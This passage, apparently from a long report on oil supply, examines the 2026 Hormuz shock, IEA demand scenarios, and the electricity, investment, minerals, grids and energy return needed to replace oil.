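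Chipmaking was more exposed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, depends on imported LNG for a large part of its electricity. Chip factories also use helium, mainly to cool silicon wafers during processing. Before the war Qatar produced roughly a third of the world's helium, as a by-product of the plants that make LNG, and most of it left through the strait. Helium is much harder to stockpile than oil because liquid helium slowly boils away. A long closure could therefore hold back chip production even in a factory that uses no oil. The IEA's reports track fuel and electricity rather than chips, so they don't show how much output, if any, the industry lost.

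Mines, building sites and cargo aircraft need diesel or jet fuel, which were among the scarcest products. In July, the drop in exports from Russia, the Middle East and Asia equalled about 20% of world seaborne trade in diesel and 34% in jet fuel. Data-centre developers are well placed to outbid other users because most of the cost of a data centre is in chips and electrical equipment. A doubling of diesel prices therefore matters much less to them than to a haulier or a farmer.

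Money was also plentiful. Fortune (2025) reported that the IEA had expected companies to invest $580 billion in data centres in 2025, more than the world spent on oil supply. The Jerusalem Post reported that the AI company Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public during the crisis.

This evidence counts against the simplest version of the claim about oil and computing, that computing stops growing soon after oil supply falls. The world lost around a tenth of its oil for most of a year, and data centres' electricity use kept growing. The shock is a weaker test of the effect on new construction, because developers had ordered the equipment for most data centres opening in 2026 before the war began. Any delay to later projects might not be visible until 2027 or 2028. The shock also hardly tested whether data centres and the replacement of oil would compete for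 transformers and copper, because no large replacement programme started.

### From months to decades

The shock differed from a permanent decline in ways that bias the evidence in opposite directions. Oil stocks and an expected surplus softened it, which makes the world look more resilient than it would be if supply kept falling for fifteen years. But the shock was also unusually harsh because it was so sudden. Nobody can design a new engine or open a fuel plant in two months, whereas a gradual decline would leave time for some of that work.

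Companies also had a strong reason not to build synthetic-fuel plants, because nearly everyone expected this shortage to end. Whether such a plant makes money depends on the price of oil over the next few decades. The IEA forecasts that in 2027 supply will rise to 108.1 mb/d while demand recovers to about 104.3 mb/d, a surplus of nearly 4 mb/d. If oil were scarce because fields were being depleted, investors would expect high prices to last and would probably invest much more in replacing it than they did in 2026.

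Even within the year, the course of the crisis was hard to predict:

| Date of IEA forecast | Expected change in world oil demand in 2026 |
|---|---|
| February, before the war | +0.85 mb/d |
| May | −0.4 mb/d |
| June | −1.1 mb/d |
| July | −1.0 mb/d |
| August | −1.6 mb/d |
| September | −2.5 mb/d |
| November | −2.7 mb/d |

The May forecast assumed that traffic through the strait would gradually resume from June. In August the IEA still expected demand to be growing again by the fourth quarter. These assumptions about the war were reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

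Within three months, the world cut its oil use by more than 5%, mainly by going without. That is a useful measure of short-term flexibility, but it is much less useful for judging how quickly lasting substitutes could spread. Some lasting responses to the shock may even help oil. Gulf producers are likely to store more crude close to customers, according to the consultant Amrita Sen, quoted in Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). That would make oil a safer fuel to depend on.

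### The outlook after the shock

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, looks ahead to 2050. Evans describes its three main scenarios. The current-policies scenario includes only policies that governments have already put into law or into force, so in effect it assumes that they abandon their other plans. The stated-policies scenario adds policies that governments have developed in detail but not yet brought into force, but doesn't assume that they will meet their broader pledges. The net-zero scenario starts with a climate target and sets out what meeting it would require. In the 2026 version of this scenario, warming overshoots to 1.7°C for decades before returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

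In a new scenario, the "additional response case", the crisis leads governments to speed up electrification, energy saving and the move away from imported fuels. The table combines this scenario's results with figures from the 2025 edition and a projection from OPEC.

| Projection | Year published | Oil demand in 2035, mb/d | Oil demand in 2050, mb/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | 2025 | – | 123 |
| IEA current policies | 2025 | 105 | 113 |
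| IEA stated policies | 2025 | 100 | 97 |
| IEA stated policies | 2026 | just over 101 | – |
| IEA additional response | 2026 | 97 | 85 |
| IEA net zero | 2025 | about 55 | – |

The 2025 figures for OPEC and for current and stated policies come from Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little between the two editions, despite the shock. The outlook puts 2024 demand at 100 mb/d, about 4 mb/d less than the IEA's monthly reports, partly because the monthly figures include biofuels. By the outlook's measure, the stated-policies figure for 2035 is slightly above 2024 demand, although it looks lower than the monthly reports' 102.3 mb/d for 2026.

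Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification. But the additional response case suggests that the effect on oil could still be gradual. In 2035, demand is 4.4 mb/d lower than under stated policies, a smaller reduction than the world's temporary cut in May 2026. Electric vehicles displace more than 11 mb/d in this case, about 9 mb/d more than in 2025, but growth in other uses of oil cancels out most of the saving, and total demand is only about 3 mb/d lower than in 2024. From 2035 to 2050, demand falls by about 0.9% a year, which is slower than the slowest decline in supply that Hirsch and colleagues considered.

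### What the scenarios leave out

Each of these IEA scenarios describes what would happen to energy use under certain policies. The IEA doesn't present any of them as a forecast or assign them probabilities. If a government repeals a policy, the scenario's condition no longer holds, but the modelling behind it may still be sound. Readers often treat the Stated Policies Scenario as the IEA's prediction, which is why critics argue about whether its conditions are realistic.

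Neil Atkinson, who used to run the IEA's oil markets division, and Adam Sieminski, a former head of the US Energy Information Administration, criticized the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*. They argued that its stated-policies scenario relied on electric-car sales that were unlikely to happen as governments withdrew subsidies and mandates. They also thought the IEA had paid too little attention to possible mineral shortages. They considered the current-policies scenario, in which oil demand does not peak before 2050, closer to reality.

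The fall in electric-car sales in early 2026 gives them some support. But their view that adoption is slowing fits America much better than China, where most new cars are already electric. Chinese cars are the main reason oil demand peaks in the 2025 stated-policies scenario. In that scenario, electric cars make up 90% of China's passenger-car sales by 2035, and Chinese oil demand is about 1 mb/d lower than in 2024.

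Supporters of clean energy complain of the opposite, that the IEA underestimated solar power's growth for many years. That record is a good reason to expect surprises in electricity generation, but a weaker reason to expect oil demand to fall faster than the scenarios show, because solar panels mostly compete with coal and gas. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, points out that fossil fuel demand falls only incrementally in four of the 2026 outlook's five scenarios.

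The IEA's revisions show how uncertain these numbers are. Atkinson and Sieminski calculate that the 2025 edition raised stated-policies oil demand over the previous year's edition by 1.3 mb/d for 2035 and nearly 4 mb/d for 2050. The 2026 edition added about another 1 mb/d for 2035. Together, these revisions moved the 2035 figure by about half as much as the whole additional response would.

In the 2025 edition, meeting demand in 2035 takes about 20 mb/d from new projects under stated policies and 25 mb/d under current policies. If oil companies planned for stated policies and demand followed current policies, the world would be 5 mb/d short. That shortage would be as large as the fall in oil use in the second quarter of 2026, but reopening a strait would not end it. Only tight oil could start to fill the gap quickly.

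## The investment, power plants and materials needed

A fast switch could replace about 38 mb/d of oil in fifteen years, but only if companies also build the power stations, batteries and cables that the new equipment needs. Estimates of how much they must build differ several-fold, partly because writers use different methods to convert barrels of oil into equivalent amounts of electricity.

### From barrels to terawatt-hours

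At 1,700 kWh of heat per barrel, 1 mb/d of oil supplies about 620 TWh of heat a year. If electric motors need a third of the energy that engines do, the driving it fuels would take about 207 TWh of electricity. Road transport burns 47 mb/d, so running all of it on electricity would take about 9,700 TWh a year. The world used 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Electrifying road transport would add a little over 30% to that.

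The electric vehicles already in use provide a check on this figure. The IEA estimates that they used about 250 TWh in 2025 and displaced 1.7 mb/d of oil, which is only 147 TWh per mb/d. At that ratio, electrifying all road transport would take 6,900 TWh.

That is probably too low, because electric cars save more oil per unit of electricity than electric lorries do. Cars and vans used about 65% of the 250 TWh and accounted for about 80% of the oil saved, so they needed roughly 120 TWh per mb/d. Lorries, buses and scooters together needed about 260 TWh per mb/d. One reason is that diesel lorries waste less of their fuel than petrol cars, so switching them to electric motors saves less. Applying 120 TWh to the 21 mb/d of petrol and 260 TWh to the 26 mb/d of road diesel gives about 9,300 TWh, or about 200 TWh per mb/d, which is close to the original estimate. The IEA's net-zero scenario, which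 has far more electric lorries, also gives about 200 TWh per mb/d in 2035.

| Method of conversion | Electricity to replace 47 mb/d | Compared with world use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the heat in the fuel | 29,100 TWh | 92% |
| Assume motors need a third of the energy | 9,700 TWh | 31% |
| Use the ratio for electric vehicles in 2025 | 6,900 TWh | 22% |

Many comparisons assume that electricity must match all the heat in oil, which makes the task look about three times as large as it is for road transport. The best known uses the "cubic mile of oil", a unit that Hewitt Crane, Edwin Kinderman and Ripudaman Malhotra popularised in a 2010 book of that name. The world burned roughly a cubic mile of oil a year, which holds about 44,500 TWh of heat. Generating that much electricity would take some 5,600 one-gigawatt nuclear reactors running 90% of the time. If all the oil went into vehicles,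 fewer than 1,900 reactors could provide the same motion.

The most commonly quoted version of the comparison is 52 nuclear plants a year for 50 years, or 2,600 in total. Each plant would have to supply 17 TWh a year to match the heat from the oil, about twice what a one-gigawatt reactor can produce. The comparison therefore seems to treat a unit of electricity as more useful than a unit of heat, though by less than the efficiency of electric vehicles would justify.

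For aircraft, counting one unit of electricity for each unit of heat in the fuel underestimates the electricity needed. If half of the electricity used to make synthetic jet fuel ends up in the fuel, replacing the 7 mb/d that aircraft burn would take about 8,700 TWh a year, nearly as much as electrifying every car and lorry in the world. The one-third ratio therefore shouldn't be applied to all 100 mb/d. Tesla, which makes electric cars and batteries, assumes a smaller saving for the whole energy system in its 2023 plan for a world without fossil fuels. According to Physics World, the plan needs 82,000 TWh a year, about half of what the world uses now.

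### Power stations and storage

The 9,700 TWh a year for road transport is an average of about 1,100 GW. Supplying it from solar or wind would take much more capacity than that, because the sun sets and the wind drops. The table is based on the assumption that a solar farm produces 13% of what it would at constant full power, a wind farm 30% and a reactor 90%.

| Source | Capacity to supply all road transport | Compared with present building |
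|---|---|---|
| Solar | 8,500 GW | 15 years of growth at the 2025 rate |
| Wind | 3,700 GW | 47 years of growth at the 2025 rate |
| Nuclear | 1,200 GW | 16 times the capacity under construction |

The growth rates come from the *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) by Ember, an energy think tank. Solar output rose by a record 636 TWh in 2025 and wind output by about 205 TWh. The nuclear comparison uses the 78 GW that the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) lists as under construction. A real system would use a mixture, but solar is the only one of the three that companies are already building at anything like the necessary speed.

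Charging vehicles with solar power at night also requires storage. Ember estimates that the 250 GWh of batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output to other times of day. At that ratio, moving half of the 9,700 TWh would take about 13 TWh of batteries. That would cover the nights but not long, dark winters, when the grid would need wind, hydropower, spare solar capacity or gas-fired power plants to make up the difference.

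The IEA puts the cost of adding a gigawatt of solar at $0.7 billion, so 8,500 GW would cost about $6 trillion. If installed batteries cost $120 per kWh, 13 TWh would add $1.6 trillion. Spread over 15 years, the total is about $500 billion a year, similar to what companies now invest in oil supply. This total doesn't include stronger grids, chargers or vehicles.

### What the cost estimates include

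Published estimates of the cost of replacing fossil fuels range from a net saving to $235 trillion, and they differ in what they include. Most cover coal and gas as well as oil, so they are much too large to use as the cost of replacing oil alone.

Tesla's *Master Plan Part 3* (2023) puts what it calls manufacturing investment at $10 trillion and storage at 240 TWh. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Tesla compared the $10 trillion with $14 trillion for continuing with fossil fuels. The $10 trillion would pay for the mines, refineries and factories that make the new equipment. It can't also cover the equipment itself, because the plan needs about 30,000 GW of renewable power, which would cost $21 trillion even at the IEA's low price for solar.

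In 2022, Mark Jacobson of Stanford University and colleagues estimated a larger cost, about $62 trillion, for 145 countries to run entirely on wind, water and solar power. Most of the money would pay for power stations, storage and transmission. They expected lower energy bills to repay the investment in about six years, largely because an electric system wastes less energy. Other researchers have disputed Jacobson's work, especially an earlier plan for the United States that relied on a huge increase in the peak output of hydroelectric dams.

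BloombergNEF (2026), an energy research company, gives the largest total. Its net-zero scenario, in which warming still peaks at 1.81°C, requires $235 trillion of investment by 2050, or over $9 trillion a year. Its base case, which assumes the use of the cheapest technologies and no new climate policy, requires about $190 trillion, so the net-zero scenario costs about $45 trillion more, or $1.8 trillion a year.

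| Estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $10 trillion | mines, refineries and factories for the new equipment |
| Jacobson and colleagues | $62 trillion | mainly power stations, storage and transmission |
| BloombergNEF, total | $235 trillion | investment across the energy system by 2050 |
| BloombergNEF, extra | $45 trillion | the amount above its base case |

The difference between total and extra spending matters most for cars. If people buy 80 million new cars a year at an average of $30,000 each, they spend $2.4 trillion a year, whether the cars are electric or petrol. Replacing the whole fleet over 17 years costs about $41 trillion, nearly all of which people would have spent on petrol cars anyway. If an electric car costs $3,000 more than a petrol one, the extra spending over those 17 years is about $4 trillion.

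Annual investment statistics differ for the same reason. BloombergNEF (2026) put world spending on electric vehicles and charging at $893 billion in 2025. The IEA counts only about $360 billion for all transport investment in 2026, even though that includes electric railways and more efficient engines. According to *Tracking energy investment*, the IEA counts only the extra cost of a cleaner vehicle over an ordinary one. If the cleaner vehicle is cheaper, as many electric cars in China now are, the IEA doesn't subtract the saving. Its figure therefore somewhat overstates the net cost of the change.

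The IEA expects the world to invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026, with about $2.2 trillion going to renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, efficiency and electrification, and $1.2 trillion to fossil fuels. Some of the fossil-fuel money could eventually pay for replacing oil. If investment in oil supply is divided according to who burns the oil, road transport's share is about $3.5 trillion over 15 years, close to half the cost of the solar farms and batteries. But companies could not save all of that $3.5 trillion, because they would have to keep supplying petrol and diesel while the fleet changed.

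Replacing oil saves an importing country more per barrel than it saves the world as a whole. At $80 a barrel, the crude equivalent of all road fuel costs $1.4 trillion a year, but part of that is profit for the producers. A country that stops importing oil saves everything it paid for those imports, including the profit, which the exporters lose. The IEA estimates that a decade of investment in efficiency and other energy sources allowed five importing economies or regions, including China and the European Union, to avoid $260 billion of fossil-fuel imports in 2025.

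### Falling costs and a fast transition

Any estimate that uses today's prices will be wrong if prices keep falling. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford focused on this problem in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). They observed that solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become cheaper as manufacturers have made more of them, while the inflation-adjusted prices of coal, oil and gas show no comparable long-run fall. They projected both patterns forward, with a range of uncertainty based on how well the same method would have predicted past prices.

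They estimated that a fast transition would cost less than a slow one, because building more equipment sooner brings its price down sooner. Replacing most fossil fuels by about 2050 would, by their estimate, save around $12 trillion compared with keeping the present system, before counting any benefit to the climate. They also showed that established energy models had greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall in the 2010s, projecting an average of 2.6% a year when the actual rate was 15%.

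Investment data since then mostly support them. The IEA reports that the cost of adding a gigawatt of solar fell from about $3 billion in 2015 to $0.7 billion in 2025. The cost of grid batteries and the extra cost of an electric car over a petrol one also fell by around 80%. Without the past decade's cost reductions, the energy investments planned for 2026 would cost nearly twice as much.

But their method applies better to equipment that factories mass-produce than to work on site. Transformers and cables have recently become more expensive, and planning inquiries do not get cheaper with volume. Interest rates also matter, because nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start. Companies in developing countries other than China pay at least twice as much to borrow as those in rich countries. BloombergNEF adds that no new low-cost energy technology has emerged to follow solar and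 batteries, despite half a trillion dollars of corporate equity over five years. The savings are therefore fairly secure for cars but much less so for synthetic jet fuel, whose price has not yet begun a similar fall.

### The 131-year forecast

The longest estimate of the time needed to replace oil was based on the stock market. In 2010 two engineers at the University of California, Davis, Nataliya Malyshkina and Deb Niemeier, calculated that substitutes for petrol and diesel would not be ready for 131 years. UC Davis' *New forecast warns oil will run dry before substitutes roll out* explains that they treated long-term investors as good forecasters because investors work hard to predict which companies will make money.

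Malyshkina and Niemeier compared the share prices of 25 oil companies with those of 44 alternative-energy companies, according to Health24's *New fuel needed before oil runs dry* (2010). The oil companies were worth far more, and the researchers took this to mean that investors expected oil to dominate for a long time.

A simplified version shows how share prices can imply a date. Suppose that selling transport fuel earns the same profit every year forever. Oil companies receive all of it until year T, and alternative-energy companies receive all of it afterwards. If investors want a return of r a year, profits that begin in year T are worth only exp(−rT) of the total today. Rearranging this gives:

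T = (1/r) × ln((P_oil + P_alt)/P_alt)

P_oil and P_alt are the stock-market values of the two groups. McIntyre, in *How Long Before We Can Replace Oil?*, offers some invented figures: oil companies worth $500 billion that pay $10 billion a year in dividends, and alternatives worth $50 billion. If the dividends are the whole profit, r is 10/550, or 1.8%, and T is 132 years. (The match with 131 is a coincidence. McIntyre used a cruder formula and got 500 years.)

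The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If investors wanted a 4% return, the same share values would give 60 years. If the return stayed at 1.8% but the alternative companies became as valuable as the oil companies, T would fall to 38 years. A stock-market boom could therefore bring the estimated end of oil forward by decades, even if no one built any new factories. Malyshkina and Niemeier used more complex equations, but they still had to infer a distant date from the relative values of two groups of companies.

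Their method also assumes that the companies in the sample will earn the future profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil will run out 90 years before alternatives are widely available* (2010) names two of them, BlueFire Ethanol and Enova Systems, and neither became a major supplier. BYD, a Chinese company that started out making phone batteries, was the largest seller of electric cars in 2025. It sold 4.6 million electric vehicles that year.

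A technology can spread quickly while its manufacturers earn very little. Solar output has grown more than tenfold since 2015, but BloombergNEF reports that overcapacity is holding down prices throughout clean-energy manufacturing. Low prices help customers but hurt the manufacturers' shares, so share prices can be weak even when replacement is fast.

Events since 2010 count heavily against the forecast for cars. *China-led EV boom cuts global oil demand by 1.7mn barrels a day* (Aris, 2026) reports that electric vehicles displaced 0.4 mb/d of oil in 2020 and 1.7 mb/d in 2025. Buyers in nearly every large market can now choose an electric car, 115 years before Malyshkina and Niemeier expected a substitute to be widely available. They could still be right that some uses of oil will last into the next century, since 1.7 mb/d is less than 2% of world demand.

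The headlines about a 90-year gap without fuel came from subtracting 41 years of remaining oil from the 131 years. This calculation had a separate weakness, because reserves grow as companies explore, prices rise and technology improves. Reserves are the part of a resource that companies have found and can extract profitably at current prices. AAPG Explorer's *ready for the future in 131 years*, a column in a magazine for petroleum geologists, pointed out that the world had had about 42 years of reserves in every year since 1990, although companies had pumped some 540 billion barrels since then.

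### Whether there are enough minerals

A dispute about metals also turns on the same distinction between reserves and resources. Simon Michaux, then at the Geological Survey of Finland, argued in a 2021 report and in later papers that the world does not have enough minerals to replace fossil fuels with renewables and batteries. He added up the vehicles, power stations and storage needed and multiplied each by the metal it contains. In one version, the first generation of equipment needs about 4.5 billion tonnes of copper, roughly five times known reserves. The shortfalls for lithium, nickel and cobalt are much larger.

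Critics accept that the amounts of metal are huge but dispute three of Michaux's assumptions. One is that reserves limit how much metal can be mined. The US Geological Survey's estimate of lithium reserves more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, to about 30 million tonnes, because high prices encouraged exploration. The Survey also estimates that discovered and undiscovered copper resources together exceed 5 billion tonnes. Michaux's supporters can fairly answer that much of this is low-grade ore, which takes more energy and water to process, and that nobody has yet shown it can all be mined at an acceptable cost.

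Storage matters far more to the result. Michaux assumed that a grid running on wind and solar would need about four weeks of storage to get through the winter, and that batteries would provide it. Four weeks of the world's present electricity use is about 2,400 TWh. At roughly 0.1 kg of lithium per kWh, the batteries would contain 240 million tonnes of lithium, eight times the reserves. Hardly any energy planner proposes this, because batteries are a very expensive way to store energy that people will use once a year. Extra wind and solar capacity, long-distance cables, hydropower, hydrogen or a few gas-fired power plants would all be cheaper. Michaux is right that seasonal storage is a problem for a system without fossil fuels, but the world could replace the oil in cars without solving it.

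The last dispute is about battery chemistry. Michaux's totals for nickel and cobalt assume that many batteries contain these metals. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, already standard in cheaper Chinese cars, contain neither, and sodium batteries don't need lithium. Both types store less energy per kilogram than nickel-based batteries, which matters little for stationary storage but more for long-distance lorries.

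Applying the same method to road transport alone gives much smaller totals. With a 60 kWh battery in each of 1.35 billion cars, a 350 kWh battery in each of 60 million lorries and 13 TWh of grid storage, the total would be about 115 TWh of batteries. These would need 11 or 12 million tonnes of lithium, well under half of today's reserves. An electric car contains perhaps 60 kg more copper than a petrol one, and a gigawatt of solar needs about 4,000 tonnes of copper. The cars and solar farms would therefore need around 115 million tonnes of extra copper, about an eighth of reserves, and the grid would need more.

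Opening mines fast enough looks harder than finding the metal. If the world used that copper over 15 years, it would need nearly 8 million tonnes a year, a third of current mine output. Batteries for every new car and lorry would take two to three times the lithium mined in 2024. *The great energy descent* estimates that a new mine takes 7 to 15 years to open. The IEA reports that investment in lithium fell by 40% in 2025 after its price dropped, though investment in copper rose by 8%. If sales of electric vehicles rise faster than mining companies expect, a lithium shortage lasting several years is quite possible, even with plenty in the ground.

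Supply is also concentrated in China, which has 80% of the world's capacity in the lithium-ion battery supply chain and 95% of its capacity to make solar wafers, the thin slices of silicon in solar panels. A trade dispute could therefore delay replacing oil. It would do less immediate harm than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did, because existing electric cars and solar panels keep working when imports stop.

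### Grids, chargers and permits

Electric cars could strain local grids long before the world runs short of electricity. If electric cars replaced all 21 mb/d of petrol, they would draw an average of about 290 GW. But if a quarter of the world's 1.35 billion cars plugged in at the same time in the evening, each drawing 7 kW, they would need over 2,300 GW, nearly two-thirds of the world's average electricity use today. Utilities can avoid most of this peak by making electricity cheaper at midday or late at night, since the average car is parked for most of the day. Electric lorry depots are less flexible. Fifty lorries charging at 200 kW each draw 10 MW, as much as a small town, and often need a new substation.

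The IEA expects the world to invest about $550 billion in grids in 2026, nearly 20% more than in 2025, and about $32 billion in public charging. Shortages have raised the price of transformers and cables, so part of the increase in grid spending will not buy more equipment. Data centres are competing for some of the same equipment. In many countries, slow permits also delay new lines, and utilities cannot solve that by spending more. The IEA recommends getting more out of existing lines in the meantime.

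Governments can also slow construction. In the United States, new federal permitting rules and weaker incentives have made renewable projects riskier. Companies there cancelled about $29 billion of industrial projects in 2025, particularly battery and electric-vehicle factories. Carmakers including Ford, General Motors, Stellantis and Honda wrote off at least $65 billion on electric vehicles in 2025 and early 2026.

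The table compares the rate of building in 2025 with the rate the fast switch would need. By the end of 2041, that switch replaces about 29 mb/d of petrol and road diesel, which takes about 6,000 TWh of electricity a year. The required rates for vehicles and batteries are for when every new car and lorry is electric.

| | 2025 | Needed for the fast switch |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars sold | 21 million | 80 million |
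| Electric lorries sold | 0.4 million | 4.4 million |
| Battery factory capacity, a year | 4.5 TWh | 6.4 TWh |
| Growth in low-carbon electricity, a year | 887 TWh | about 1,200 TWh |

The world's battery factories already have close to the capacity required. The IEA expects their annual capacity to pass 6 TWh in 2026 if companies finish the projects they have announced. Factories rarely run at full capacity, and grid storage will take some of their output, but perhaps 50% more capacity would probably be enough. Sales of electric lorries, however, are less than a tenth of the necessary level.

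Growth in low-carbon electricity leaves little to spare for the fast switch. According to Ember, low-carbon generation grew by 887 TWh in 2025 while total demand grew by 849 TWh, so other uses took nearly all the new supply. The fast switch would add about 400 TWh a year to demand, although this overlaps with the 849 TWh, which already includes some growth in electric vehicles. To cover everything, low-carbon generation would have to grow about a third faster than it did in 2025. If solar output kept rising by 30% a year, low-carbon generation would be growing that fast by 2027. But the IEA forecasts that renewables will grow by a little over 8% in 2026, which implies an increase similar to that of 2025. It also expects investment in solar to fall from about $400 billion to $365 billion, partly because panels are cheaper.

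If low-carbon generation grows too slowly, coal and gas power plants will supply some of the electricity for vehicles. Electric vehicles would still reduce oil use, but they would cut carbon emissions by less, and countries that import gas would become more dependent on it.

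## The energy spent on building the new system

Making solar panels, batteries and cables takes energy, and factories use nearly all of it before the finished equipment supplies any. While energy is plentiful, this is just another industrial demand. If oil supply were already falling, the factories would compete with drivers and households for what was left. Some peak-oil writers think this competition would make a fast replacement impossible. Whether they are right depends on how much energy the equipment takes to make and how soon it produces that much.

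### Energy return and payback time

The usual measure is the energy return on investment (EROI), a source's lifetime output divided by the energy spent on it. Net energy is what remains for everyone else:

net energy = gross energy × (1 − 1/EROI)

| EROI | Share of output left as net energy | Gross output needed for 100 units of net energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
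| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 3 | 67% | 150 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

A fall in EROI from 50 to 20 barely reduces the net energy a source supplies, while a fall from 5 to 2 reduces it by more than a third. At an EROI of 1, a source produces only as much energy as it uses.

The energy payback time is the number of years a source takes to produce as much energy as people spent on it. If they spend it all at the start, the payback time equals the source's lifetime divided by its EROI. A wind turbine that lasts 40 years and has an EROI of 20 has a payback time of two years.

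*The Energy Trap* (2011), a post by the American physicist Tom Murphy on his blog Do the Math, put the EROI of oil at around 20, down from more than 100 in the industry's early days. It put wind power at about 20 too, nuclear power at 15, solar power at 10 and oil sands at 5. Solar panels then took three or four years to generate as much energy as was used to make them. That time has since fallen, partly because manufacturers use less silicon and the cells convert more of the sunlight. Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems estimates that recent rooftop systems take roughly 1 to 1.5 years in northern Europe, and less in sunnier places. A system that takes 1.2 years and lasts 30 has an EROI of 25.

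### Why the published figures disagree

EROI depends on where analysts measure it. *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way for improved integrated assessment* (Delannoy, Auzanneau and colleagues, 2023), a joint statement by 22 researchers, distinguishes between the wellhead, the point of use and the useful stage, where energy becomes motion or heat. Refining and delivery can take more energy than extraction, so petrol at the pump has a much lower EROI than crude oil at the well. Comparing crude at the well with electricity at the socket is therefore biased in oil's favour. At the point of use, fossil-fuelled electricity often has a lower EROI than solar, wind or hydropower, even when the figures for renewables include several hours of storage.

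Electricity gains on petrol again when EROI is measured at the useful stage, after the energy has been turned into motion. If a petrol engine turns 25% of its fuel's energy into motion and an electric car turns 85% of its electricity into motion, electricity with an EROI of 3 moves a car about as far per unit of energy invested as petrol with an EROI of 10.

Researchers also disagree about how to compare electricity with heat. Suppose a solar farm takes 100 units of heat to build and produces 40 units of electricity a year. If a unit of electricity counts the same as a unit of heat, the farm's energy payback time is 2.5 years. But a power station with 40% efficiency would have burned 100 units of fuel to make the same electricity. If the electricity is counted as the fuel it replaces, the payback time is one year. Over a 30-year life, the farm's EROI is 12 by the first method and 30 by the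 second. Payback times of around a year, including Fraunhofer's, generally use the second method. That is reasonable where the electricity replaces fuel in a power station or a car, but it overstates the return where the electricity has to be turned into synthetic fuel.

Storage also lowers the EROI of solar power. Supplying all road transport with solar power would take about 9,700 TWh of electricity a year and 13 TWh of grid batteries. Making a kilowatt-hour of battery capacity takes perhaps 300 kWh of energy, so making the batteries would take 3,900 TWh, or about five months of the solar farms' output. If the batteries last 15 years, the grid needs two sets over the life of the panels. Making both sets, and losing about 5% of the electricity in charging and discharging, would reduce the solar farms' unit-for-unit EROI from 12 to just under 9.

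### Murphy's energy trap

Murphy's post describes a country that uses 100 units of energy a year and expects to have only 98 the next. To fill the gap, it builds a source that will supply 2 units a year for 40 years, with an EROI of 10. Building the source takes 8 units, or four years of its output. If the country uses all of that energy at the start, it has 92 units left for everything else, compared with 98 if it had built nothing.

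This is the energy trap. The replacement makes the shortage worse at first, so politicians have little reason to choose it. Building more at once doesn't help, because adding 8 units of supply would take 32 units of energy. Oil sands avoid the trap despite their low EROI, because companies spend most of the energy as they produce each barrel. An operator with an EROI of 5 can fill a gap of 2 units by producing 2.5 units and using 0.5 of them in production.

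The same sum gives a simple rule:

share of supply spent on building = payback time × share of supply replaced each year

If new equipment produces as much energy in one year as it took to build, replacing 2% of a country's annual energy supply takes 2% of one year's supply. The country therefore has no less energy in the first year than if it had built nothing, and more in every year after that.

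The rule also shows how long the sacrifice lasts. If the country builds nothing, it loses 2 units in the first year, 4 in the second and n(n + 1) in total after n years. If it replaces every lost unit, it uses 2p units a year to build the replacements, where p is the payback time in years, or 2pn in total. The two totals are equal after 2p − 1 years, whatever the rate of decline.

| Payback time | Share of supply used to replace 2% a year | Years until total losses match those of doing nothing |
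|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8% | 7 |
| 2.5 years | 5% | 4 |
| 2 years | 4% | 3 |
| 1 year | 2% | 1 |

No country could start at full speed, so Do the Math also gives a version in which building accelerates over ten years until it adds 4 units of supply a year. With a four-year payback, the energy left for other uses falls to about 86 units in years eight and nine. A government would be strongly tempted to cancel the programme after five years, because doing so would immediately raise the energy available from 87 units to 94. With a one-year payback, the low point is 94 units, and cancelling after five years gains nothing.

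French nuclear power provides a historical check. Murphy estimates that France replaced about 2% of its total energy use each year for 15 years. With an EROI of 15 and a 40-year life, a reactor takes 2.7 years to produce as much energy as its lifetime requires, so construction would have taken about 5% of the country's energy, or less than 3% if half of the energy was needed later, to mine and enrich uranium. France cut its oil use by a third between 1973 and 1985, and its economy still grew. However, France could import energy from a world whose supply was not permanently falling, which would not be possible in Murphy's scenario.

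Murphy also treats energy as a single pool, which overstates the trap for oil. Factories that make solar panels and batteries run mostly on electricity, much of it from Chinese coal. Mines and cargo ships need diesel, but building the new system would use far more coal and gas than oil. During an oil shortage, much of the energy for construction would therefore come from burning more coal, which would raise carbon emissions but not worsen the shortage.

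### Net energy across whole economies

A few researchers have applied this accounting to the world's energy system. *Energy requirements and carbon emissions for a low-carbon energy transition* (Slameršak, Kallis and O'Neill, 2022) examines 14 published pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C. For 27 energy technologies, it estimates the energy needed to build, run and dismantle the equipment and to deliver fuel or power to users. In its middle estimate, the energy system uses about 14% of the world's final energy between 2020 and 2030.

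RMI's figure for the energy used to run the fuel system was less than 2% of final energy, but it left out most of the fuel that oil fields and refineries burn in their own operations.

Slameršak and colleagues found that net energy per person falls by 10–34% at some point in the transition. The largest falls, of 28–34% between 2015 and 2030, occur in the pathways that phase out fossil fuels fastest. Most of the fall comes from the pathways' assumptions about efficiency, so it is not strong evidence for the energy trap. A household that swaps a gas boiler for a heat pump uses less energy and stays just as warm, but this counts as a fall in net energy in the model. In a pathway where energy use grows strongly over the century, net energy dips only temporarily.

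Slameršak and colleagues also found that the EROI of the whole energy system could rise in the long run if most of the new supply came from wind and solar. It fell in pathways that relied on bioenergy and carbon capture, both of which use a lot of energy. The calculation leaves out electric vehicles, chargers and other equipment that people buy to use the new energy, so it underestimates the total energy needed to build the new system.

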